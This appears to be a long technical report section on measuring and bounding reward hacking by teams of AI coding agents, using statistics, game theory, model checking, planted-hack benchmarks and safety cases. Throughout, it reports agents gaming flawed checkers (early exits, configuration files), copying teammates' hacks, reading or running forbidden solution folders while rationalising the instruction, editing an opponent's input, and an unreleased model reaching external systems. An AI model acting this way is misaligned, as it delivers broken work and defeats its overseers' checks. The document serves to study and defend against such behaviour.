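Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), had more success with a network that mixes the two designs. In 720 games that began with a ring already on the board, the original cyclic adversary succeeded 24% of the time against this network, compared with 70% against a conventional one. But they did not train a new adversary against their network, and every defence above that faced a new adversary failed. KataGo has since moved to a transformer design, which the Go analysis service AI Sensei, in *Transformers are here*, describes as significantly stronger. That the new design is stronger on average does not show that the weakness is gone, since KataGo was already superhuman when the first adversaries beat it.

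### When a search finds nothing

In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, some adversaries did poorly against the program they had trained to beat. A developer who stopped after one of those rounds might have judged the program secure, but the final adversary beat every earlier version. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the weak adversaries had got stuck during training and that the versions they faced were no more robust than the last.

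EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a null result whose cause is less certain. EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with flawed checkers, covering 26 kinds of exploit, and used reinforcement learning to see whether models would discover the exploits. Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, and Qwen used fewer than 5%.

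The larger Qwen model could therefore find many hacks that it rarely used unprompted. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen models don't readily carry a habit of hacking from one problem to another, which would mean the null result partly reflects a real property of the models. But the group could study only the training runs it could afford, and a longer search might have produced a different result. The null result was not evidence that the problems themselves were safe. These experiments used single agents, and a search over teams can get stuck in many more places.

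Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that an optimiser can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss common ones if it varies the wrong part of the input. For example, a developer who trains co-players but never varies the task will miss a hack that depends on an unusual task. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes methods that vary more than the co-player, including MAESTRO, which chooses the environment and the co-player together. This widens the search but makes it harder to complete.

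### Making rare hacks common

Importance sampling estimates how often a rare event happens by making it common in the simulator and then correcting for the change. In the group of ten agents described earlier, each agent has a 2% chance of starting out hacking, and the whole group ends up hacking if at least three start that way. This happens in about one run in 1,160.

The tester instead simulates agents that start by hacking with probability 30%, so about 62% of runs tip. Each run then counts with a weight equal to its probability under the real agents divided by its probability under the altered ones. A run with k initial hackers has weight

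(0.02/0.3)ᵏ × (0.98/0.7)¹⁰⁻ᵏ.

The table shows a typical set of 1,000 runs.

| Initial hackers | Runs | Weight of each run | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 383 | not needed, as the group does not tip | 0 |
| 3 | 267 | 0.00312 | 0.834 |
| 4 | 200 | 0.00015 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 103 | 0.000007 | 0.001 |
| 6 to 10 | 47 | below 0.000001 | almost 0 |

The contributions add up to about 0.864. Dividing this by 1,000 runs gives the correct rate, 0.000864. An ordinary test would need about 460,000 runs to be equally precise.

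In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied this method to harmful answers from single language models. They altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model and reweighted the results. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Testing each request only a few times can miss harmful answers. In ordinary sampling, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of harmful requests when each was asked once, but gave at least one to 74% of them when each was asked 10,000 times.

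The method is valid only if the altered model can produce every harmful output that the real one can, and in practice it must produce each kind often enough to appear in the sample. Suppose the group of ten also tips whenever the checker crashes, which happens in one run in 1,000. If the tester raises the agents' hacking rate but leaves the crash rate alone, 1,000 runs have a 37% chance of containing no crash. The estimate would then be less than half the true rate, and the tester could not detect the error from the results.

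Long runs are also a problem because the weights multiply at every step. Suppose the square of the weight averages 1.1 per step and the steps are independent. Over 100 steps, the square of the combined weight averages 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. By a common rule of thumb, that many altered runs may be only as informative as one ordinary run. One way Angell and colleagues limit the problem is to alter only the start of an answer and let the original model finish it. But a team of agents may need to go wrong at several points in a long run, and this method works less well in that case.

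Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely path to a failure instead of estimating how often failures occur. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) developed it to find collisions in simulations of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In a multi-agent simulation, a learning algorithm controls the chance events, such as which agents start by hacking and whether the checker crashes. Its score is the sum of the logarithms of those events' probabilities, with a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. It therefore learns to cause failures through events that are as likely as possible.

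In the group of ten, the run in which the checker crashes and nobody starts by hacking has probability 0.00082, so it scores −7.1. A run without a crash in which three particular agents start by hacking has probability 0.000007 and scores −11.9. The algorithm should therefore find the crash. But there are 120 ways to choose three agents from ten, so tipping without a crash is almost as common as tipping with one, and fixing only the crash would roughly halve the rate.

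### Extrapolating from the riskiest tasks

Jones and colleagues estimate risks in deployments much larger than the test. They sample many outputs for each query and record the share that show the unwanted behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. In a large deployment, most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one in n queries exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log p(n) tends to follow a power law in n, which means −log p(n) shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold. They fit this trend to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extrapolate it to larger n.

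Suppose the company applies this to its coding team, running each of 1,000 tasks many times. One task in 100 leads to hacks in more than 0.01% of runs, and one in 1,000 in more than 0.1%. The base-10 logarithms of these rates are −4 and −3, so the logarithm shrinks to three quarters of its size when tasks become ten times rarer. Extending this pattern gives −2.25 for one task in 10,000 and −1.69 for one in 100,000. The company should therefore expect about one task in 100,000 to lead to hacks in more than 2% of runs, although it has tested only 1,000 tasks.

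Jones and colleagues fitted such forecasts to between 100 and 1,000 queries and tested them on up to 90,000. Their prediction for the riskiest query in a set of misuse attempts was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. It was below the true value in 34% of cases. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to investigate further, but too imprecise to certify a rate.

The extrapolation also requires that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the test is large enough to reach the part of the distribution where the trend holds. Users who adapt to the model break the first condition. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

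For teams of agents, the "query" has to include the co-players and the shared record as well as the task. A hack that appears only above a certain group size, or after a group passes a tipping point, may not follow a trend fitted below that point. The method also has no data to fit if no hack occurs during testing. Jones and colleagues often avoided this problem by calculating the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly, but a hack by several agents can take too many forms for that.

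### Guarantees for a fixed list of strategies

Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald developed guarantees for simulation-based games, in which nobody can write down the payoffs but a simulator can produce noisy samples of them. Each player has a fixed, finite list of strategies, and the tester simulates every combination until all the estimated average payoffs are probably within a margin ε of their true values.

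Such estimates can rule out equilibria. In a true equilibrium, no player gains by switching strategies. The estimate for a player's current strategy can be too low by at most ε, and the estimate for an alternative too high by at most ε, so switching appears to gain at most 2ε in the estimated game. A list of every combination of strategies where no switch appears to gain more than 2ε therefore contains all the true equilibria. If no combination on the list involves hacking, the real game has no hacking equilibrium.

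Suppose each of the four coding agents can write honest programs, use the early exit or supply a configuration file. There are 3⁴ = 81 combinations and four average payoffs for each, or 324 numbers to estimate. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all 324 at once) gives the number of runs for each combination:

ln(2 × 324/0.05)/(2 × 0.05²) ≈ 1,894.

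About 153,000 runs would therefore give 95% confidence that every estimate is within 0.05 of its true value. The researchers' algorithms can reduce this number by dropping combinations once the data rule them out as equilibria.

This does guarantee absence, but only for equilibria among three strategies. It does not cover a fourth strategy that nobody listed, and giving each agent ten strategies already produces 10,000 combinations. Agents that have not settled into an equilibrium may also still hack. Any error in the simulator carries over to the guarantee.

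### Checking every state of a model

Model checking can cover behaviour outside equilibrium. A model checker is a program that checks every state a formal model can reach to determine whether a stated property always holds. For the coding team, the property might be that no submission enters the record unless a reviewer has read it. If the property fails, the checker can usually produce a sequence of steps that breaks it.

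Researchers have verified communication protocols in this way, as well as the fault diagnosis of an autonomous underwater vehicle. Chen, Forejt and colleagues (2012) analysed an example closer to reward hacking, a scheme for sharing electricity among a handful of households. Households were supposed to delay some of their consumption when demand was high. The researchers found that some households could do better by ignoring the rule, and that a simple punishment removed this incentive.

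Kouvaros and Lomuscio have shown that, for some kinds of system, checking groups up to a certain size proves a property for groups of every size. This would solve the problem of group size, but only for agents that follow simple, known rules. Nobody can list the states of a large language model for such a check, so the company would have to replace each agent with a simplified description. A proof about the description would apply to the agent only if the description allowed everything the agent might do.

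### Why equilibria are hard to find in general

Even when the company knows every payoff, checking for a bad equilibrium can be difficult. Gilboa and Zemel (1989) proved that deciding whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives each player at least a certain payoff is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only moderately with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Conitzer and Sandholm (2008) extended this result to many other properties, including whether a player uses a particular action in some equilibrium, which is what the company wants to know when that action is a hack.

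The difficulty comes from mixed strategies, in which players choose at random among several actions. A simple method checks every pair of action sets that two players might mix. With 30 actions each, there are about 10¹⁸ pairs.

These are worst-case results. Equilibria without random choices are easy to find once the company has a complete table of payoffs, and many games with mixed equilibria are manageable in practice. Gilboa and Zemel also showed that similar questions are easy to answer for correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal can coordinate the players. The company can therefore still analyse a small game, but the results make it unlikely that a fast general method will ever rule out hacking equilibria in large ones.

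### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies only to the agents, rewards and communication channels in the formal model. A formal model of OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation, as the company intended it to run, would have contained no channel between the agents. A proof that they could not coordinate would have been correct for that model, but the real agents could communicate through their message board.

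Formal verification can also succeed on the wrong statement. The fake proofs in the DeepMind run passed Lean's checks because they were valid proofs of something the researchers had not asked for.

A more conservative model would let the agents take any action, so the proof would not depend on their policies. The property would then hold only if the surrounding software made the hack impossible.

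### Removing the opportunity

The company can do this for the early exit. A repaired checker would run each submitted program in an isolated process, send it inputs and check the outputs itself instead of relying on an exit code. A program that exits before answering would then fail the test.

This holds for every program, so no co-player, message or shared record can make the early exit earn a reward. The company doesn't have to predict what the agents will do or how often. It only has to show that the checker works as designed, that submitted programs cannot alter it, and that no other route leads to the reward. These conditions are still demanding, and a later software update could break them, but they concern a small piece of ordinary code.

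The company can also restrict what the agents can do, for example by blocking submissions that contain configuration files. Wang and colleagues' rule against early passing was one such restriction. It weakened KataGo only slightly, since the restricted version still won about 46% of games against the original. They checked the cyclic adversary's games and found that it never won through the passing trick. But it still won with its ring-shaped attack, so removing one exploit can leave another just as damaging.

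A stricter limit would let agents choose only from a short list of approved procedures. Skalse and colleagues proved that some useful unhackable reward exists for nearly any finite list. The company could check its own reward by comparing every pair of procedures, which means 45 comparisons for a list of ten. This would rule out hacking within the list, provided the company knew the true value of each procedure under every co-player profile. However, limiting agents to the list would remove most of the flexibility that makes coding agents useful.

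How much a repair guarantees depends on how broadly the company defines the hack. Fixing one of EleutherAI's 26 kinds of exploit leaves the other 25. To rule out every submission that passes without working, the company needs a checker that accepts only correct programs. This is possible for tasks with a complete formal specification, where the checker can require a proof of correctness and keep agents from changing the specification. Most customers' requests have no such specification.

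A repair also does not guarantee that agents will stop trying the exploit. Like Cahyono's colluding pairs, coding agents might continue out of habit, but any program that exits early would now fail.

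## What weaker assurances can simulated tests support?

Once the company has repaired its checker, it can test the early exit again and report that the trick no longer earns a point. This claim is useful, though much weaker than a guarantee that the agents never hack. Simulated tests can support several limited claims like this, some much more firmly than others.

### A named hack exists

Simulated tests give the strongest support to claims that a particular hack works, for example that a program can pass the checker by exiting early. One confirmed run is enough to show this. The company should save the program, the task, the shared record and the software versions so that others can reproduce the result.

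The claim fails if the detector mistook honest work for a hack, or if the hack is a simulator artifact that the real checker would reject. Hu and colleagues checked their detector by reading 400 submissions it had counted as hacks, half early exits and half configuration files. All 400 were hacks, so by the zero-failure bound, probably fewer than 1% of such detections are mistakes.

### A known hack no longer works in the tested setting

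After a repair, the company can test the new checker on saved copies of the hack and as many variants as it can devise, without waiting for agents to produce them. It should also submit honest programs, because a checker that rejected everything would stop the hack too. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) studies how to automate such repairs while still accepting legitimate solutions, and whether a weaker model can make a checker robust against hacks by stronger ones.

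A new variant of the hack can make the claim false, especially if the company has only told its agents not to use the hack. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) gave agents programming tasks and left the solutions and tests in a folder called "admin". They told some agents not to read the folder's content. One of these agents ran the files, then reasoned that this might be acceptable because the instruction mentioned only reading.

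Blocking one way to cheat may also leave others open. According to NIST, the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%. The drop suggests that the block stopped some cheating, but the models could still have found answers elsewhere.

### One design produces fewer hacks than another

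The company can also compare two versions of its team. It needs to run both with the same tasks, co-players, durations and detector, and to see enough hacks to tell the versions apart.

Vaid made such a comparison in the networks described earlier. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating if honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% if they stayed silent. Each figure comes from only four networks. If all four networks with warnings had less cheating than all four silent ones, chance alone would produce that result one time in 70.

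Vaid's experiments with smaller teams support the same conclusion. When one teammate had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated if there was no warning, compared with 12 of 80 after one warning and 2 of 80 after two. But the kind of warning and the setting mattered. When the cheat had no label, a chat message cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. When the record labeled the cheat as accepted, an honest agent's note in the record barely reduced cheating, from 81 of 84 agents to 78. The evidence therefore supports a claim only about particular warnings under particular conditions.

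Hu and colleagues tested a different safeguard, a separate verifier that accepts or rejects each submission. In their tests, a planning agent that had learned to hack wrote plans for coders that had not. With up to 16 attempts per problem and no verifier, these plans led coders to submit at least one hack on up to 41% of problems, depending on the coder's model. With plans from an ordinary planner, the figure never exceeded 1%.

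The researchers then paired 13 models as coders with the same 13 as verifiers. If a verifier rejected a submission, the team could revise it. Every verifier reduced the share of problems on which the team delivered a hack, and several brought it to zero or nearly zero. But most verifiers accepted more hacks when the researchers told them the submission had passed all its tests, so this comparison also depends on the design.

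Even the verifiers that let through almost no hacks rejected some genuine solutions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submissions are hacks, and a verifier rejects 95% of the hacks and 20% of the genuine solutions. The company then delivers two or three hacks instead of 50, but only 760 working programs instead of 950. It has to measure both effects to decide whether the verifier is worthwhile.

The company also has to decide whether to count delivered hacks or attempted ones. The AI reviewer in Vaid's study rejected nearly every cheat, but about a third of the agents that saw those cheats still went on to cheat. The reviewer therefore looks very effective when delivered hacks are counted and much less effective when attempts are.

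Small differences take many runs to detect. If the runs are independent, about 77 per design give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hack rates of 30% and 12%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 0.2% and 0.1% with the same reliability takes about 23,500 runs per design. If neither design produces a hack, the test cannot rank them.

### When a comparison survives simulator error

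A simulator can give the wrong hack rate for two designs and still rank them correctly. Suppose the simulated checker crashes twice as often as the real one, and agents hack only during crashes, at the same rate per crash in simulation and reality. Both designs then hack about twice as often in the simulator, so the ratio between their hack rates stays about right. The ratio also stays about right if the detector misses half of the hacks under each design.

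Vaid's results show that a comparison can generalize across models even when absolute rates do not. When he added a note to the shared record admitting that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, from 61% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A tester who had studied only GPT-4.1 could have correctly predicted that the note would reduce copying in the other two models, but would have misjudged the size of the reduction.

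A comparison of two designs can fail if the test's errors affect one design more than the other. For example, simulated agents might read every warning, while real agents with hundreds of messages to process skip most of them. The simulation would then overestimate the value of warnings. Adding a verifier might also lead agents to disguise their hacks. The detector would then catch a smaller share of them, making the verifier look more effective than it is.

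Simulated tests can also miss a difference between models if the tasks are easy enough for honest programs to pass. Hu and colleagues asked models to combine four agents' programs into one final program. When a hacked program and an honest one had both passed, neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor Claude Opus 5 delivered any early exits. When the early exit was the only program that had passed, Opus 4.7 delivered a hack in 43% of cases and Opus 5 in 2%.

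If nobody knows whether the errors affect both designs equally, the difference between two rates could be wrong by up to 19 percentage points, twice the maximum error of 9.5 points calculated earlier. This is more than the 18-point difference between Vaid's networks with and without warnings. To rely on a comparison, the company therefore needs some reason to think that the simulator's errors affect both designs equally.

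NIST also notes that benchmarks with loopholes put models that follow the intended rules at a disadvantage to models that cheat. A company that chose between teams of agents by score alone could pick the team that hacks more.

### The hack rate is below a stated bound

A bound on the hack rate is harder to support than a comparison because errors no longer cancel. It can still be useful if the company states its conditions. For its coding team, the company might write:

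> The company found no reward hacks in 3,000 independent runs of two hours each. The runs used the listed tasks, tools and co-players, in groups of 4 to 16 agents. The detector catches 80% of planted hacks. If it catches the same share of other hacks, the company can be 95% confident that at most 0.125% of runs under these conditions contain a hack. This claim no longer holds if any model, tool or co-player changes.

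The earlier formula gives 3/(3,000 × 0.8) = 0.125%. At two hours each, the 3,000 runs take 250 days on one copy of the system, or two and a half days on 100 copies.

The bound applies to the tested mix of groups, not to each group size. If the company divided the runs equally among the 13 sizes, it ran about 231 with groups of 16. For that size alone, the bound is about 1.6%. A customer who always uses 16 agents should rely on this higher figure.

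The claim also leaves out simulator error and untested kinds of job, so the company has to account for both before applying it to real work. It should stop relying on the bound if runs last longer than two hours, groups have more than 16 members, or the shared record grows larger than it did in the test. The claim may still be true beyond those limits, but the company needs new evidence for it.

### Planting hacks to measure a detector

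The company could get its 80% sensitivity figure by planting hacks that a program can recognise. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) wrap an existing task in software that every action passes through. This wrapper gives the agent extra abilities, such as opening files, and plants opportunities to cheat. For each planted hack, a function returns 1 if an action uses it and 0 if not, so nobody has to judge the agent's behaviour afterwards.

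Testers can check another detector against these records. If the wrapper records 50 hacks and the company's detector flags 40 of them, the detector's estimated sensitivity is 80%. With so few hacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 90%. If the true sensitivity is 66%, the bound in the claim above rises from 0.125% to about 0.15%. These figures apply only to the kinds of hack that were planted.

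Roth and colleagues used the method to measure how often models hack. They adapted 21 text games, eight of them for two players. In the two-player games, an agent could find a file containing its opponent's instructions. It could also try to manipulate the opponent instead of outplaying it, by editing a file whose content the opponent received every turn.

Across 12 models, agents read the opponent's instructions in an average of 17.5% of three-game sequences and edited its input in 3.8%. GLM-5.1 read the instructions in 60% of sequences, while five models never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro edited the opponent's input in 31.4% of sequences, and no other model exceeded 5.7%. In a separate experiment with five models, telling agents that their opponent was weak or highly capable made little difference.

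The published percentages imply about 35 sequences per model. Even if these were independent, finding no hacking in any of them would only put an upper bound of about 8% on a model's hacking rate. Roth and colleagues rightly count whole sequences instead of single games, because when agents kept their memories over ten games of the word puzzle Wordle, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again.

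The two-player results concern agents that cheat against an opponent, and only one of the two players had access to the files. They don't measure whether hacks spread between teammates or whether agents cooperate on a hack. To test the coding team for cooperation, the company would have to plant opportunities to hack that need both a coder and a careless reviewer.

The terminal version is closer to real programming, but each agent works alone. The researchers put the "admin" folder into 89 tasks and installed software to record every access to the planted files. They tested five models with different instructions, collecting 2,225 runs. The table shows the percentage of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

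| Model | No warning | General warning | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 16.3 |

The general warning told agents that the environment might contain a hacking vulnerability and that they should avoid it. This roughly halved the hacking rate for four models, while naming the folder almost completely stopped those models from hacking. But developers can only name hacks they already know about, so the general warning is the better guide to how agents might treat unknown hacks. Every model still hacked at a substantial rate after receiving it.

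The rates without a warning are harder to interpret because a file in the folder described the folder's contents but did not explicitly prohibit agents from reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had found a reference solution in the tests and offered to redo the work without it. An agent that openly reports what it did may simply have misunderstood what the user wanted.

The researchers describe their method as "sound but not complete". Every recorded access is real, but an agent that cheats in some other way counts as honest. Other benchmarks rank the models differently. The researchers also ran four of the models on ImpossibleBench, which uses contradictory tests. Of those four, GLM-5.2 had the highest hacking rate under the researchers' own method but the lowest on ImpossibleBench. On a third benchmark, EvilGenie, none of the four hacked in more than 2% of cases.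 Low rates for one kind of planted hack are therefore weak evidence about other kinds.

### No hack found by a search of stated effort

The weakest useful claim is that a search found no hacks. The company should state which models searched, how many attempts they made, what instructions they had and whether they could read the checker's code. A stronger model, more attempts or better access could reveal a hack that the search missed.

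*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening* describes a large search of this kind. The researchers asked three advanced models to hack 1,860 programming tasks without seeing the code that checked the answers. The models found hacks in 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they found hacks in 47 of 89 tasks. For the other 1,451 of the 1,860 tasks, the search shows only that these models did not find a hack under these conditions.

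How reassuring it is to find no exploits depends on how many the search usually finds. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its checker contains an exploit. If its search finds 90% of exploits, finding nothing lowers that chance to 9%. If the search finds only 35%, roughly what EleutherAI's models achieved on unfamiliar exploits when told to look for them, the chance is still 39%. The company can estimate the success rate by planting exploits, but the estimate applies only to the kinds it plants.

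### Will a hack spread?

The company can also test what happens after a first hack, which may take far fewer runs than showing that first hacks are rare. To do this, it estimates the propagation factor R, which must be below 1 for a small share of hacked work to shrink.

Suppose each agent sees five earlier programs, and agents that see no hacks produce honest passing work 30% of the time. The company plants one hack among the five programs and runs 50 independent agents. If none copies it, the 95% upper bound on the copying rate is 5.8%. R is then at most 5 × 0.058/0.3, or about 0.97. By comparison, it takes 3,000 clean runs to show that first hacks occur in at most 0.1% of runs.

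An R below 1 also limits the damage from each first hack. If every round has the same amount of passing work, the expected number of hacks, including the first, is 1/(1 − R), which is 2 if R is 0.5, 5 if it is 0.8, and about 33 if it is 0.97. A company that wants to keep hacking rare therefore needs R well below 1.

The claim covers only small shares of hacked work and the form of hack that the company planted, not how often agents will invent a hack themselves.

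A verifier can lower R by keeping hacks out of the shared record. Hu and colleagues show that if it accepts a share a_H of hacks and a share a_N of other passing work, the new value is

R × a_H/a_N.

This assumes the shares stay the same however many hacks the coder has seen, and that agents respond to the filtered record as before. The earlier estimate of R for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks was 3.40 when the hack came with a justification. A verifier that accepts 20% of hacks and 90% of other work would lower it to 0.76. A stricter verifier that accepts 10% of hacks and 30% of other work would lower it only to 1.13, so hacks would still spread. The stricter verifier stops more hacks, but it also removes too much of the honest work that would dilute them.

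If the true value were 6.34, the top of that estimate's confidence interval, R would be 1.41 even with the verifier that accepts 20% of hacks and 90% of other work.

### Combining the claims in a safety case

None of these claims alone would justify deploying the team. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long used them in safety-critical industries. A safety case states its assumptions and lists its defeaters, which would undermine it if true.

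For the coding team, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| The early exit cannot earn a reward | Design of the repaired checker, tests with saved hacks | An update reopens the flaw |
| At most 0.125% of runs contain any hack | 3,000 clean runs | The detector misses a new kind of hack, or real jobs differ from the tests |
| Hacks in the shared record die out | Tests with planted hacks show that R is at most 0.5 | Agents invent a more persuasive version |
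| Staff can stop an affected team within a day | Drills with planted hacks | Staff dismiss a real alarm as false |

The company then has to show that the remaining risk is tolerable. If a thousand teams each complete 12 runs a day, a rate of 0.125% means that up to 15 runs a day will contain hacks. If each of these runs puts one hack into a shared record and R is 0.5, each day's work will eventually lead to about 30 hacks, including the original 15. This might be acceptable for small internal tools but not for medical software.

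*Clear, Compelling Arguments* gives the general definition, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) shows how to list defeaters in a worked example. One unresolved defeater in the example is that a company might restrict which teams can use an agent but fail to notice prohibited use. The paper suggests monitoring as a possible remedy and cautions that an unresolved defeater does not necessarily mean the case will fail.

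The worked example relies heavily on controls over the agent and less on showing that the agent lacks dangerous abilities, so many defeaters that would defeat an argument from inability alone do less damage. Controls can help the coding team's case in the same way. One undetected kind of hack can invalidate a case that rests only on clean tests, but the same hack may do limited harm if the company also resets the shared record daily and checks important programs independently.

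### What deployment adds

A staged release can test the assumptions that connect the simulation to real work. In the first stage, the company can record how many jobs fall outside the listed tasks and co-players. If 40 of 2,000 do, about 2% of jobs are of untested kinds, and the worst-case bound rises from 0.125% to roughly 2.1%. The company can then reject those jobs, test them or accept the higher bound.

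Monitoring can also show that the bound was wrong. In the example with a thousand teams, a detector that catches 80% of hacks should flag at most 12 runs a day on average. If the runs are independent, it would flag 25 or more on fewer than one day in 1,000. A day with 25 confirmed hacks is a strong reason to withdraw the claim, whether the cause is a change in the agents, an error in the simulator or a hack that many teams share.

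A low flag count is weaker evidence because the detector may miss the same kinds of hacks in deployment that it missed in testing. Customers provide a partly separate check, since a program that passed its tests by exiting early will not do what they need. But their complaints may arrive weeks later, and they may never notice a hack in code they rarely use.

Incident reports can reveal hacks that no tester thought to plant. After reading about OpenAI's agents, for example, a company could plant a hidden message board in its next test and measure whether its detector notices agents using it. A report from another developer can also defeat an existing safety case. If it describes a hack that the company's detector cannot recognise, the company's estimate of the detector's sensitivity was too high, even though nothing in its own system has changed.

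Real incidents have already changed how developers work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal testing. OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while strengthening its safeguards.

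### What developers and regulators ask for now

Developers' safety policies generally call for repeated testing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. It also notes that developers may revise their policies as they learn more about the risks.

New laws add further requirements. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act. The framework's risk assessments apply to covered models that the company has released and, in some cases, to models used only inside the company, where the risk is that they might get around oversight. Including internal models matters for reward hacking because the incidents at OpenAI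 described earlier happened during training and evaluation.

According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under the EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. These triggers resemble the condition that a claim based on testing lapses when a model or tool changes. They are more useful than a fixed date because a team's shared record or co-players can change many times in six months.

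However, the framework defines its scope by model, while multi-agent reward hacking depends on the whole team. A company can combine models from several developers, give them a shared record and later replace one of them, all without any developer changing its model. The developers' assessments may help the company choose models, but the company has to test the team they form.
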